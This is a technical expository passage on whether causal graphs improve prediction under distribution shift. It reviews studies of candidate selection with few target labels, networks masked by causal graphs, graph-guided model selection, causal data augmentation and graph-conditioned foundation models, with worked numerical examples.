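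### A change in the target's own mechanism

Now let the effect of the cause change in the linear example, while the symptom's mechanism stays the same:

Y := aX₁ + U
X₂ := Y + V

The variables X₁, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a = 1 in training. The causal predictor is X₁. It differs from Y by (a − 1)X₁ + U, so its mean squared error is (a − 1)² + 1. If the effect of X₁ on Y reverses, so that a = −1, the error rises from 1 to 5.

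The all-feature predictor, (X₁ + X₂)/2, does better here. Its error is [(a − 1)² + 2]/4, which is 0.5 in training and 1.5 after the reversal. A predictor that outputs X₂ alone has an error of 1 for every value of a. The symptom depends on the disease, however the disease arises, so using it limits the increase in error as long as the disease still produces the symptom in the same way. The advice to drop anti-causal features is therefore wrong for this kind of shift.

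But no choice of inputs recovers the new relation between X₁ and Y. After the reversal, the best predictor is (X₂ − X₁)/2, with an error of 0.5, and nothing in the training data indicates the minus sign. If X₁ is the only input and a could be either 1 or −1, the lowest error a linear predictor can guarantee is 2, which it achieves by always predicting 0. Shifts in hidden confounders can also change the relation between X₁ and Y.

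An engineer needs labelled cases from the new distribution to learn what has changed. How many depends on what else is available.

### Choosing between predictors with a few labelled cases

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied linear regression with d features in a common situation where there is plenty of labelled data from an old (source) distribution but only a small number n of labelled cases from the new (target) distribution. They represent causal knowledge as a list of M feature subsets whose relation to the variable being predicted may be the same in both distributions. For each subset, they train a linear model on the source data and use it as a candidate predictor.

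Kostin and colleagues list more than one candidate model because causal knowledge is usually incomplete. In their skin cancer example, the graph has two causes and two symptoms. The populations differ in skin tone, which affects how one symptom appears, and nobody knows whether the other symptom is stable. One candidate therefore uses only the causes, and another adds the possibly stable symptom. Kostin and colleagues always include the model that uses all features as well.

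The key quantity is each candidate's risk margin, which is its average squared error on the new distribution minus that of the best candidate. A large margin makes a bad candidate easy to recognise.

The obvious method is to compute each candidate's average error on the n labelled cases and choose the candidate with the lowest. These averages fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√n, so the method may need margins of that order. Kostin and colleagues proved that a more careful procedure needs margins only of order log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates. Ignoring constants, two candidates with a margin of 0.01 then require about 100 labelled cases instead of 10,000. Going from 2 candidates to 512 multiplies the number of cases this procedure requires by 9.

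They also proved that the dependence on the margin is unavoidable. With two candidates and unlimited source data, in some situations no method can reliably choose the better candidate from fewer than about 1/margin cases. In their proof's construction, with n cases and a margin of 1/(16n), any method that picks one of the two candidates has at least a 7/16 chance of picking the worse one in one of two possible versions of the new distribution. Blending the candidates does not avoid the problem, because with too few cases any method can incur an excess error of at least one eighth of the margin, with a probability that does not shrink. The lower bound covers only two candidates, and whether longer lists require the factor log(M) is an open question.

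In this regime, choosing the worse of the two candidates adds less than about 1/n to the error, while training on the new cases alone typically adds about d/n. A list of good candidates can therefore be valuable when d, the number of features, is large, even if nobody can tell which candidate is best.

### The two-step procedure

Choosing from a list is risky if every candidate is bad, for instance because the target's mechanism has changed. Using the old data can then give a worse predictor than ignoring it, which researchers call negative transfer. Kostin and colleagues' procedure starts with a safeguard against this.

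The procedure splits the labelled cases from the new distribution into two halves and trains an ordinary linear model on the first half. It then keeps only the candidates whose predictions match that model's to within a tolerance of order d/n. If none remain, it returns the ordinary model.

Otherwise it moves to the second half of the cases and averages the remaining candidates, giving more weight to those that predict well. It rejects candidates whose predictions are far from this average, now with a much smaller tolerance of order log(number remaining)/n, and repeats. When a round rejects nothing, the procedure returns the average. If a round would reject every candidate, it returns the one closest to the average.

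With high probability, the result satisfies

excess error ≤ min{ C·d/n, ε + Δ + 3r }

up to a term for the allowed probability of failure. "Excess" means above the best linear predictor for the new distribution. The first entry is the usual cost of training on the new cases alone, so the procedure is never much worse than that. In the second entry, ε is the best candidate's own excess error, Δ is the largest margin too small to detect, and r is the error from having limited source data. If the margins are large enough, Δ is zero.

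The theorem assumes bounded variables and features that do not duplicate one another. It also requires a minimum number of cases, which grows roughly in proportion to d but does not depend on the desired accuracy. With ten features, an ordinary regression needs on the order of 1,000 cases for an excess error of 0.01. At best, the procedure needs on the order of ten, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

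A small example with exact errors shows how the margin varies with the shift. Two causes, X₁ and X₂, add up with noise to give Y, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄, each equal Y plus noise. All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new distribution, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra amount t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. With unlimited source data, the causal predictor has an error of 1 for every t. Adding the stable symptom X₄ reduces it to 0.5. The all-feature predictor has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so it has the lowest error of the three until t reaches about 1.22.

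The table compares the all-feature predictor with the one that uses the causes and X₄. The last two columns give the order of the number of labelled cases that the careful procedure and the obvious one need.

| Shift t | Error with all features | Margin | 1/margin | 1/margin² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.056 | 18 | 324 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.007 | 150 | 22,500 |
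| 2 | 0.78 | 0.278 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.833 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The choice is hardest at t = 1.2, where the wrong choice increases the error by only 0.007. The positive result also requires the best candidate's excess error to be small compared with the margin or with 1/n. Near t = 1.2 that excess is about 0.16, so the theorem does not guarantee that 150 cases would be enough.

Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with four and with eight labelled cases, using lists that reflected different amounts of causal knowledge. The shortest list contained the two candidates in the table, and the longest contained all 16 subsets of the features. For small shifts, the length of the list made almost no difference. For medium shifts and four labelled cases, the procedure did worse than the stable predictor, and longer lists generally made it worse. With eight cases, the gap narrowed. For large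 shifts, all the lists gave an error close to 0.5, including the one that used no causal knowledge, because a large shift makes bad predictors so easy to spot that a few labelled cases are enough to rule them out without the graph. In this example, the graph was most useful for medium shifts with very few labels.

Knowing only some of the target's causal parents can be worse than knowing none. Invariant causal prediction looks for feature subsets with a stable relation to the target and returns the features they all share. If two source environments differ only in X₁, the method returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause of the target, but a predictor based only on X₁ has an error of 2 + t² in the new distribution because it does not account for the shift in X₂.

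Even when the full causal graph is known, the list of candidate feature subsets can be long. Kostin and colleagues constructed a case in which all features but one are parents of the target, only the remaining feature's mechanism can shift, and the engineer knows all this. A list guaranteed to include the best subset for each possible shift must then contain more than half of all subsets, or at least 513 of 1,024 when there are ten features.

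### Tests on physical and biological data

The clearest test on real data used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source, two polarisers and several light sensors. Its builders know the causal graph and can intervene on individual parts. Kostin and colleagues predicted one sensor's reading in a system of nine variables, with the omitted variables acting as hidden confounders. They used three source environments with 10,000 cases each and a new environment with a strong shift. The candidate feature subsets were those that passed a test for a stable relation across the source environments.

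On 6,000 held-out cases, averaged over 50 runs, the model trained on the pooled source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The two-step procedure had low error with few labelled cases, and had an advantage over the obvious method as the number of labelled cases grew. These results support the method for choosing among candidates. They are weaker evidence for the value of a known graph, because the candidates came from tests on the data even though the true graph was available.

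The second test was to predict the brightness of the light from existing images taken by a camera in the tunnel. A pretrained image network, CLIP, turned each image into 512 numbers. The candidates were 21 linear models, trained on different combinations of three source environments with three training methods. The models trained on all the source data had high errors in the new environment with every training method. The obvious selection method suffered negative transfer, although its options included a model trained on the new cases. Of the methods that used new labels, only the two-step procedure successfully moved between the best candidate and the model trained on those labels. These results are averages over only five runs.

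In both tests, the researchers set the procedure's tolerances from the estimated noise in the data. This worked best in practice but may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiments do not test the guarantee.

They also applied the procedure to gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The source data came from untreated cells and from three experiments that each suppressed one gene, and the new environment was the suppression experiment with the largest shift. They varied the number of labelled cases from 5 to 60. Many unrecorded genes affect the recorded ones, and invariant causal prediction rejected every feature subset. They therefore used all 512 subsets as candidates, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

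## Simulations with networks restricted to each variable's causes

The examples so far mostly use linear predictors. Simulations can test whether neural networks trained on limited data get the same benefit from a causal graph. Researchers choose a graph and generate data from it. They can build the true graph into one network and a wrong graph into another, and compare their errors after an intervention.

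### From graph to mask

An adjacency matrix stores a graph as a table of ones and zeros. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if variable j is a parent of variable i, and 0 otherwise. For the chain from smoking through cancer to weight loss, the matrix is:

| | smoking | cancer | weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **smoking** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cancer** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **weight loss** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

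Scherrer and colleagues turn such a matrix into a predictive model in three steps.

1. Each variable gets its own small network, which outputs a probability for each value the variable can take.
2. The network receives the whole record, but a masking layer first multiplies every input by the matching entry in that variable's row. The row of ones and zeros is the mask.
3. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the networks assign to the training data. In practice this means minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a network gave to the value that occurred. A patient with cancer adds 2.3 to this total if the network's output was 10%, and 1.0 if it was 36%.

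A zero in the mask replaces an input with 0 for every patient, so the output cannot depend on that input, however strongly the input correlates with the target. The cancer network here receives only smoking. The smoking network's row in the mask is all zeros, so it can only learn how common smoking is in the training data. A one allows the network to use an input but doesn't force it to, because training can still give that input a weight close to zero. CSHTEST, the graph-testing method of Jiang and colleagues, uses the same kind of mask.

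### Structured Neural Networks

With masked inputs, predicting N variables takes N network evaluations. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, predict all the variables in a single pass through one network. Because the outputs share hidden units, an input could affect outputs that are not allowed to depend on it. To prevent this, they mask the connections between layers instead of the inputs.

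Each layer of connections has its own mask of ones and zeros. Multiplying these masks gives a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of routes from input j to output i. The network matches the graph if this product has zeros in the same places as the adjacency matrix.

In the cancer example, a network with one layer of four hidden units could have two units that receive only smoking and two that receive only cancer status. The cancer output connects to the smoking units, the weight-loss output connects to the cancer units, and the smoking output connects to nothing. The product is then the matrix above with each 1 replaced by a 2, because the network has two paths for each arrow in the causal graph.

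Many sets of masks satisfy the condition. Chen and colleagues look for one with as many routes as possible, because they hypothesize that more connections let the network learn better. Finding the best set is NP-hard, and an exact solver became too slow beyond about 20 variables. Their faster method copies the non-zero rows of the adjacency matrix into the first mask until every hidden unit has a row. It then connects each hidden unit to every output that may use all of that unit's inputs. The method runs almost instantly with thousands of variables. The exact solver found more routes, but its networks were not clearly more accurate.

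Restricting a network to each variable's causes mainly improves accuracy when there is little training data. The comparison network, MADE, lets each variable depend on all the variables before it in a fixed order. For 15 variables, that allows 105 arrows, and with few samples a network can fit chance correlations along any of them. A sparse graph would rule out most of these arrows. On simulated binary and Gaussian data, the restricted network modelled new samples better than MADE, especially when the training set was small.

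Chen and colleagues also put their masks into normalising flows, networks that turn simple random noise into samples resembling the data. They trained these on 1,000 samples of 15 variables and scored them by −log p on test data, where lower is better. The masks lowered the score from −3.09 to −3.55 for one type of flow, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and from −1.85 to −4.01 for another.

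These results are all in-distribution. Chen and colleagues also tested how well models predicted the average of each downstream variable after an intervention, using linear systems of 5 and 10 variables. At every training size, the flow with the full graph had lower error than CAREFL, an earlier flow that uses only the causal order. This test is closer to distribution shift, but the model was given the variable that had changed and its new value.

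### The same network with different graphs

Scherrer and colleagues tested prediction after interventions that were absent from the training data. They generated data with 10 or 20 categorical variables from random graphs of three densities, with roughly one, two or three arrows per variable. Randomly initialised networks served as the true mechanisms. The training sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 samples. At test time, a hard intervention replaced one variable's mechanism with a uniform random draw, and the models predicted each variable from the others in the same record.

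All the models had the same architecture, with 64 hidden units for each variable. They differed in their masks and training methods:

| Model | Inputs for predicting a variable |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | its parents |
| Reversed graph | its direct effects |
| Skeleton | its parents and direct effects |
| Learned graph | its parents in a graph estimated from the data |
| No graph, ordinary training | all other variables |
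| No graph, meta-learning | all other variables |

Meta-learning here means training a network so that a small update adapts it well to a new distribution. The meta-learning and learned-graph models used training data from other interventions, while the rest trained only on data without interventions.

With little training data, the causal models had a lower average error than the models without a graph. The gap was wider when the graph was sparser and when there were 20 variables rather than 10. This fits the sample-size explanation, because with 20 variables and a sparse graph, a model without the graph predicts each variable from 19 inputs, while a causal model uses about one.

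Having fewer inputs does not fully explain the result, because the reversed graph has as many arrows as the true graph but did worse than both the true graph and the skeleton in every setting. The learned graph did worse than the true graph when data was scarce, because the algorithm could not yet identify the arrows. It caught up as the training set grew, though more slowly on dense graphs.

In the 20-variable comparison, the skeleton model had the lowest average error at every density and training size. This model uses anti-causal features, which are dangerous according to the robustness argument.

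### Why the average hides the failures

Scherrer and colleagues scored different groups of variables separately to find out where each model went wrong. They did this for sparse graphs of 20 variables with 1,000 training samples, where the models' averages were similar.

The models that used effects could predict the parents of the intervened variable very badly, and their scores on those parents varied widely. For example, if an intervention sets weight loss at random, the skeleton network for cancer still uses it as a symptom. Its predictions get worse, like those of the all-feature predictor in the linear example at b = 0, while the causal network's error does not change.

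The causal models did worse on the intervened variable and on root variables, which have no parents. After an intervention, the intervened variable no longer depends on its parents, so their values contain no information about it, but its effects still do. A causal network has no inputs for a root variable, while a skeleton network can predict the variable from its effects.

These gains and losses can offset each other in the average. A random graph with 20 variables and 20 arrows has about eight roots on average, and the intervened variable has about one parent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using effects improves the score by 0.2 for each of eight roots and worsens it by 1 for the intervened variable's one parent. The average over all 20 variables then improves by 0.03, even though the prediction for that parent is much worse.

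A randomly placed intervention also rarely affects the symptoms of any particular target, because a variable in such a graph has about one direct effect and the chance of hitting it is about one in 20. But if a hospital predicts a single disease and its screening policy or equipment is likely to change how a symptom appears, the relevant score is the one for parents of the intervened variable, where the causal graph has a clear advantage. If the symptoms are stable, the skeleton model is the better choice.

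The simulations therefore provide evidence that a correct graph protects against large errors when an effect of the target shifts, as the minimax theorem predicts, and, separately, that it reduces the data needed to train the network.

### Adapting to an intervention

Scherrer and colleagues also measured how quickly each model recovered when it received a few samples from the new distribution. They started from models trained on 1,000 samples and updated the weights by gradient descent.

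A causal model should need less updating after an intervention because each of its networks represents one factor of the causal factorisation. A hard intervention on a variable with three parents changes only that variable's factor, so only one network needs updating. In a model without a graph, the networks for the three parents need updating too, because they predict the parents partly from the intervened variable.

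The models with graphs adapted considerably faster than those without. Models with the true or learned causal graph did slightly better than those with the skeleton or the reversed graph. Given 1 to 10 new samples, the models without a graph overfitted, fitting the peculiarities of those samples and becoming worse on others, sometimes after a single update. Their updates also changed many networks that the intervention had not affected, whereas the causal models changed mainly the network for the intervened variable.

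An engineer can enforce this by updating only that network, if it is clear which variable has changed. Scherrer and colleagues proposed a method for when it isn't. It computes each network's average −log p on the new samples, sᵢ, and scales that network's update by

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/t)

The worse a network predicts the new samples, the larger its update. Lowering the number t concentrates the updates more strongly on the networks that predict worst. For example, if one network has a score of 2 and nine others have a score of 1, the first gets 45% of the total weight at t = 0.5 and 94% at t = 0.2. In tests on causal models with 10 variables, this method did nearly as well as updating only the correct network, even without information about where the intervention was. After ten updates on very few samples, unrestricted updating had started to overfit, while both restricted methods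 were still improving.

### Wrong arrows

These simulations satisfy the assumptions of the robustness argument almost perfectly. The data contains every variable, so there are no hidden confounders, and the causal mask matches the true graph exactly. The variables are categorical, so the networks never have to extrapolate beyond a numerical training range.

Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024) tested networks with wrong causal graphs in *CaTs and DAGs*. They built masks into an ordinary network and into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their simulated system has a treatment, an outcome, a variable through which the treatment partly acts, and a fourth variable that is an effect of both treatment and outcome. In one wrong graph, all the other variables were inputs for predicting the outcome. The other wrong graph lacked one arrow and had another reversed.

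On unshifted test data, the transformer with the true graph had a mean squared error of 1.00, compared with 0.56 for each wrong graph. The true graph excludes a variable that the outcome causes, which is a useful predictor as long as nothing shifts. Choosing between the graphs by this error would therefore have meant rejecting the true one. Under shift, the masked networks remained stable, while the unmasked ones were highly sensitive. The true graph also gave the best estimate of the treatment's effect, with an average error of 0.06, compared with 2.31 and 1.38 for the wrong graphs.

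The exact figures may not be reliable. The reported error of 0.56 cannot come from the equations printed in the paper, which imply that no predictor of the outcome can have an expected error below 0.67. However, the direction of the difference matches what theory predicts.

Vowels and colleagues advise including an arrow when in doubt, since leaving one out is the stronger assumption. A network can learn a near-zero weight for an unnecessary input, as *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes, which supports the advice. But this requires enough training data in which someone has intervened on that input. Without such interventions, an effect of the target gets a large weight because it predicts the target well, as in the simulation by Vowels and colleagues. The advice is therefore reasonable for a variable that may or may not be a cause, but risky for one that may be an effect. *Use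 What You Know* (2026) notes that a pretrained model that takes a graph as input will also estimate a causal effect wrongly if the stated direction is wrong and the data cannot reveal the true one.

### Hidden variables and learned graphs

*CausalProfiler* (2025) compares methods for estimating treatment effects on simulated linear systems of 10 to 15 variables, with 1,000 samples from each. Hiding 60% of the variables made the estimates significantly worse. One of the methods, DeCaFlow, can handle hidden confounders, but it needs the full graph, including the hidden variables. These results concern treatment effects, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction under shift.

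In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) studied prediction under shift with hidden variables and an imperfect graph. In the simulations, several agents move through rooms and corridors, and a network predicts the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The agents' intentions influence their actions but do not appear in the data. Ghosh estimated a graph from recordings of the agents and used it as a soft mask, which can weaken an input without removing it, then compared the result with a model that had no graph. Ghosh also varied the share of random actions in the training recordings.

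More accurate estimated graphs went with better out-of-distribution predictions because random actions made the graphs more accurate and separately gave the networks more varied training data. Across 1,240 trained models, graph error and out-of-distribution prediction error had a correlation of 0.59 within comparable groups. The correlation was 0.69 for the model without a graph, even though that model never used the estimated graph. With the share of random actions held fixed, the correlation was −0.01.

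The graph-testing claim needs caution when researchers compare models trained on different datasets, because a better graph can accompany a lower out-of-distribution error without causing it.

The mask helped in some situations. In one test, two doors had swapped states, a combination absent from training. The masked model's error in predicting the agents' own state was 0.03, compared with 2.37 for the model without a graph. Neither model predicted the doors correctly, but the mask kept the misleading door inputs from distorting the other predictions. In a stretched version of the same room, where the agents had only a partial view, the masked model's error in the area covered by the training data was 0.53 times that of the model without a graph. With a full view, the mask increased the error.

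When Ghosh changed the movement rule so that agents who walked into a wall came out on the opposite side, the mask made no difference. This agrees with the theory, because a graph does not contain the movement rule. But the change hardly raised any model's error, so a mask could not have helped much. Deliberately corrupting the mask increased the error in all six groups of environments, by median factors ranging from 1.16 to 17.9.

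Ghosh's results are weaker evidence about strict masks built from a known graph. In the two-door room, the soft mask left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open, so the model was close to having no mask. The hidden variables, the agents' intentions, were also relatively harmless because they affected the next state only through actions that the network received as inputs. A hidden cause that acts on both the parents and the target directly is a harder problem, as in the anchor regression example where the confounder shifted.

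## Using the graph as a guide: model selection, added data and graph-conditioned models

A mask restricts in advance which inputs a network may use, so a wrong zero permanently removes information. A graph can also guide a predictor without constraining its connections. Engineers can use the graph to choose among trained networks or generate extra training data, or they can supply it as an input to a model pretrained on many simulated causal systems.

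### Choosing among trained networks

Because a network's weights start at random values, two networks with the same architecture and training data can rely on different features, even if their validation errors are almost equal. In *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, Kyono and van der Schaar (2019) use a causal graph to choose between such networks.

1. Split the data into three parts. Train every network on the first part and stop when its error on the second stops improving.
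2. Run each network on the third part, and replace the recorded values of the target with the network's predictions.
3. Measure how badly the graph fits this altered data.
4. Choose the network with the lowest value of

r = λf + h

Here f is the misfit from step 3, h is the network's mean squared error on the third part, and λ sets the weight of the misfit. Before computing f, Kyono and van der Schaar delete the arrows that leave the target, because a shift could make any effect of the target misleading.

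They measure misfit with the Bayesian information criterion, which combines the likelihood of the data under a graph with a penalty for the graph's size. All the networks face the same graph and the same number of cases, so the penalty cancels. What remains is proportional to

Σᵢ H(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

where H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a variable that is left once we know its parents. Replacing the target changes only one term of this sum, because after the deletion the target is not a parent of anything. The ranking therefore depends on how much a network's output varies among cases whose target has the same parent values. Apart from the arrows into the target, the graph has no influence.

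In the cancer example, the causal predictor outputs 10% for every smoker, so its entropy is zero. The all-feature predictor outputs 36% for the 14% of smokers who have lost weight and 6% for the others, so its entropy is 0.58 bits. Its mean squared error is lower, at 0.079 against 0.090. With entropy measured per case, the causal predictor scores better when λ exceeds about 0.02. The method gives up some in-distribution accuracy to avoid relying on weight loss, and λ determines how much.

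Kyono and van der Schaar make λ smaller when the graph is uncertain, dividing it by the number of Markov equivalent graphs that could also be true. The rest of their formula for λ uses test performance, which an engineer does not have in advance. For real data they set λ to 1.25, based on their simulations.

### Evidence for graph-based selection

Their first demonstration predicts breast density from oestrogen levels and genetic instability, using simulated data. They trained 100 identical networks and tested them on nine datasets in which the noise had different means and variances. Validation error correlated very little with the average error on these shifted datasets, but the combined score tracked that average better.

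They then drew random graphs with 4 to 64 variables and generated 10,000 cases from each. At test time, the noise of at least one variable had a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, instead of 0 and 1. They again trained 100 networks and repeated the procedure 100 times for each dataset. The ten networks with the best combined scores had lower errors on the shifted data than the ten with the lowest ordinary errors. The score also helped when a causal method had already removed the unstable features.

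For a continuous target, another possible explanation is that entropy falls when a network shrinks all its outputs towards a constant, and these cautious outputs may do better on shifted data whatever the graph. Kyono and van der Schaar added or reversed arrows into the target and selected networks with the altered graph. The further the graph was from the true one, the worse the selected networks performed under shift. Shrinking the outputs lowers the entropy under any graph, so it cannot be the whole explanation. When they only removed arrows from the true graph, selecting with the graph still worked better than selecting by ordinary validation error.

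The results on real data are less convincing. Kyono and van der Schaar used four public datasets, about abalone, bike rentals, exam scores and powerlifting, and held out the top or bottom 20% of one variable in each. The score selected better networks on all four. But they filled gaps in their graphs with a discovery algorithm run on the entire dataset, so the held-out rows influenced the graphs. The exam scores were also artificially generated.

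Kyono and van der Schaar ran a medical test that is closer to actual use, with data on 46,817 heart failure patients from 30 clinical studies. They trained networks on one study to predict survival time and tested them on the others. Choosing networks with the graph again gave lower errors than choosing them by ordinary error. Part of this graph also came from the discovery algorithm.

Teshima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Incorporating Causal Graphical Prior Knowledge into Predictive Modeling via Simple Data Augmentation*, point out that the method has no theoretical justification. It can also choose only from the networks it is given, so if all 100 rely heavily on weight loss, the best-scoring one will too.

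One advantage of f is that it requires only inputs and predictions, so an engineer could compute it on unlabelled cases from the new distribution. *Selecting Treatment Effects Models for Domain Adaptation Using Causal Knowledge* (Kyono, Bica and colleagues, 2021) addresses this situation for models that estimate how much a treatment would help each person. Ordinary validation is impossible for such models even with labels, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment.

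### Recombining observed values

Teshima and Sugiyama use the graph before training. The graph's conditional independences imply that some combinations of values are possible even if they never occur in a small dataset, so Teshima and Sugiyama add those combinations to the training data.

Suppose cancer causes both weight loss and a cough, and neither symptom affects the other. The graph is weight loss ← cancer → cough, and the records contain three patients:

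| Patient | Cancer | Weight loss | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | no | no |

Given cancer status, the two symptoms are independent, so we can pair the weight loss of either cancer patient with the cough of either cancer patient. This gives four combinations: the two original ones, a patient with both symptoms, and a patient with neither. The two cancer patients had a total weight of 2/3, so each combination gets 1/6. Patient C, the only one without cancer, has nobody to exchange values with and keeps a weight of 1/3.

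The new rows change what a predictor would learn. In the original records, the only patient without symptoms is healthy, so the estimated cancer risk for such a patient is 0%. In the enlarged data, the rows without symptoms have a total weight of 1/6 for patients with cancer and 1/3 for healthy patients, so the estimated risk is 33%.

Most real records contain continuous measurements, and two patients rarely have exactly the same values. The general method therefore builds each new record one variable at a time, in causal order, and favours values from patients whose parent values are similar to those already chosen. When there are no hidden confounders, the probability of copying variable j from patient i is

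K(p − pᵢ) / Σₖ K(p − pₖ)

where p contains the parent values in the new record, pᵢ contains those of patient i, and K is a function that is largest when its argument is zero. Multiplying these probabilities gives the new record's weight. With 100 patients and 11 variables there are 10²² possible records, so the method drops a partial record as soon as its weight falls below a threshold. The training loss then gives equal weight to the original data and the enlarged data, as a precaution against errors in the graph.

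Teshima and Sugiyama proved a bound on the resulting predictor's error that holds if the graph is correct. The extra records reduce overfitting, but judging which patients are similar introduces some error.

They tested the method with boosted decision trees on six datasets. Experts had supplied the graphs for two of them, one on signalling proteins in cells (853 observations) and one on social status (1,380). On these two, the average error fell by 3% to 7%, most clearly when they trained on 10% to 40% of the data, which is 85 to 341 cases for the protein dataset. They used an algorithm to estimate the graphs for the other four datasets. The error fell by up to 4% on two wine datasets with small training sets and improved little elsewhere.

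None of these tests involves distribution shift, as Teshima and Sugiyama state. The method also offers no particular protection against shift, because the recombined records preserve the relation between cancer and weight loss found in the training data. The gains therefore support the finding from masked networks that a graph can reduce the amount of data needed, but not the claim that it makes networks more robust to shift.

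### Later tests and a method that uses the arrows' directions

Even the benefit for small datasets is uncertain. Poinsot and Leite (2023, *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation*) gave the method the correct graph, tested it on simulated data, and found that it needed at least 300 observations to improve predictions. With fewer, too few cases have similar parent values for the method to exchange data between them. The method also spread outliers into the new records, and it worked well only for a narrow range of thresholds. It helped more when there were more variables, because larger graphs with the same number of arrows per variable imply more independences.

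Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, create new records without judging similarity between patients. They fit a regression of each variable on its parents and store the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. To create a record, they draw values for the root variables from the data, then follow the graph in causal order, predicting each remaining variable from its new parent values and adding a randomly chosen residual.

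This requires noise that is additive and independent of the parents, but it lets the method use the directions of the arrows. Recombination uses only conditional independences, so it cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Gajewski and colleagues proved that knowing the graph reduces the expected prediction error by C/N, where N is the number of cases and C depends on the system. A simple chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with noise of variance 1, shows where the gain comes from. When X₃ is predicted from the other two variables, the true coefficient of X₁ is zero, but an ordinary regression estimates it anyway, which adds about 1/N to the error. Knowing the graph removes this extra error, which is about 0.01 with 100 cases and 0.001 with 1,000.

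They also proved that only independences involving the target's Markov boundary reduce the error in predicting the target. The boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Detailed knowledge of a distant part of the graph therefore does not improve the prediction.

The clearest test used the same kind of laboratory light tunnel as the experiments with a few labelled cases. Gajewski and colleagues supplied the tunnel's known graph and predicted each variable from all the others with boosted trees. With 100 training cases, adding data from resampled residuals gave the lowest average error. It reduced the error for any single variable by at most 0.23 and increased it by at most 0.006. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts. The recombination method did worse than no added data at every sample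 size.

The next table gives average errors when the graph came from a discovery algorithm instead. Each dataset had 100 original cases. For the three generation methods, the predictor trained only on generated records, which is a harder test than adding those records to the original cases.

| Dataset | Original data | Resampled residuals | Recombined values | Diffusion model without a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
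| Light tunnel | 0.422 | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.483 |
| Proteins | 0.998 | 0.766 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| White wine | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.874 | 0.757 |
| Red wine | 0.587 | 0.635 | 0.831 | 0.586 |
| Boston housing | 0.364 | 0.457 | 1.886 | 0.371 |

Resampling beat the original data on two of the five datasets, and the 95% interval for the proteins is wide, from 0.55 to 1.50. A diffusion model, which learns to generate records without a graph, beat it on three. A learned graph is therefore not a reliable substitute for a known one here. All of these errors were measured in-distribution.

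### Giving the graph to a pretrained model

A newer approach, called a causal foundation model, trains one large network on many simulated causal systems. For each system, a program draws a random graph, random mechanisms and random noise, then generates a table of observational data and, separately, outcomes after an intervention. The network receives the table and a query, such as "what will Y be if someone sets T to 2?", and learns to output a probability distribution for the answer. It can then be used on a new table without retraining.

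*Use What You Know* (2026) adds a further input, an ancestral matrix that records causal knowledge. The entry for a pair of variables is 1 if the first is known to cause the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if neither is known. This format suits expert knowledge better than a list of direct causes does. For example, doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, but a detailed biological graph would have several steps in between. The order of events also sets many entries to −1, because a later measurement cannot cause an earlier one.

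The network is a transformer, which repeatedly updates its representation of each variable with a weighted mixture of information from the others. For each pair of variables, the matrix raises the score that determines the weight if one is a known cause of the other and lowers it if it is a known non-cause, by an amount learned in training. A second component summarises each variable's position in the whole graph, and using both together worked best. A strict mask, which blocks known non-causes completely, gave very poor probability estimates in systems with 50 variables.

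### When the graph can change the prediction

Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, derive a condition for the graph to help. An ideal model with no graph averages its predictions over all the causal systems that could have produced the table, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Supplying the correct graph G changes those weights. With D for the table and y for the outcome, the average reduction in −log p is

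E[ KL( p(y | D, G) ‖ p(y | D) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. On average, then, a correct graph cannot make an ideal model worse, and it helps only if it changes the predicted distribution.

*Use What You Know* has an example with two variables:

Y := 0.25T + noise

The noise is Gaussian, and ordinary observations cannot determine whether T causes Y or Y causes T. Suppose both variables have mean 0, and someone sets T to 2. The expected value of Y becomes 0.5 if T causes Y, but stays at 0 if Y causes T, because changing T then has no effect on Y. A model without the graph gives each direction a probability of one half, so its average prediction is 0.25. If T does cause Y, giving the model that direction moves its prediction to 0.5.

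Now suppose nobody intervenes and we observe a case with T = 2. The expected value of Y is 0.5 whichever way the arrow points, so with plenty of data, knowing the direction doesn't improve the prediction.

Zhu and colleagues' model shows the same pattern in simulations. They tested it on 500 systems with types of functions that were absent from training, giving it 1,024 observations from each. These are its mean squared errors:

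| Query | Without graph | With true graph |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome under the treatment the case actually received | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| Outcome if someone assigns the other treatment | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| Same, when the original outcome is also known | 0.607 | 0.572 |

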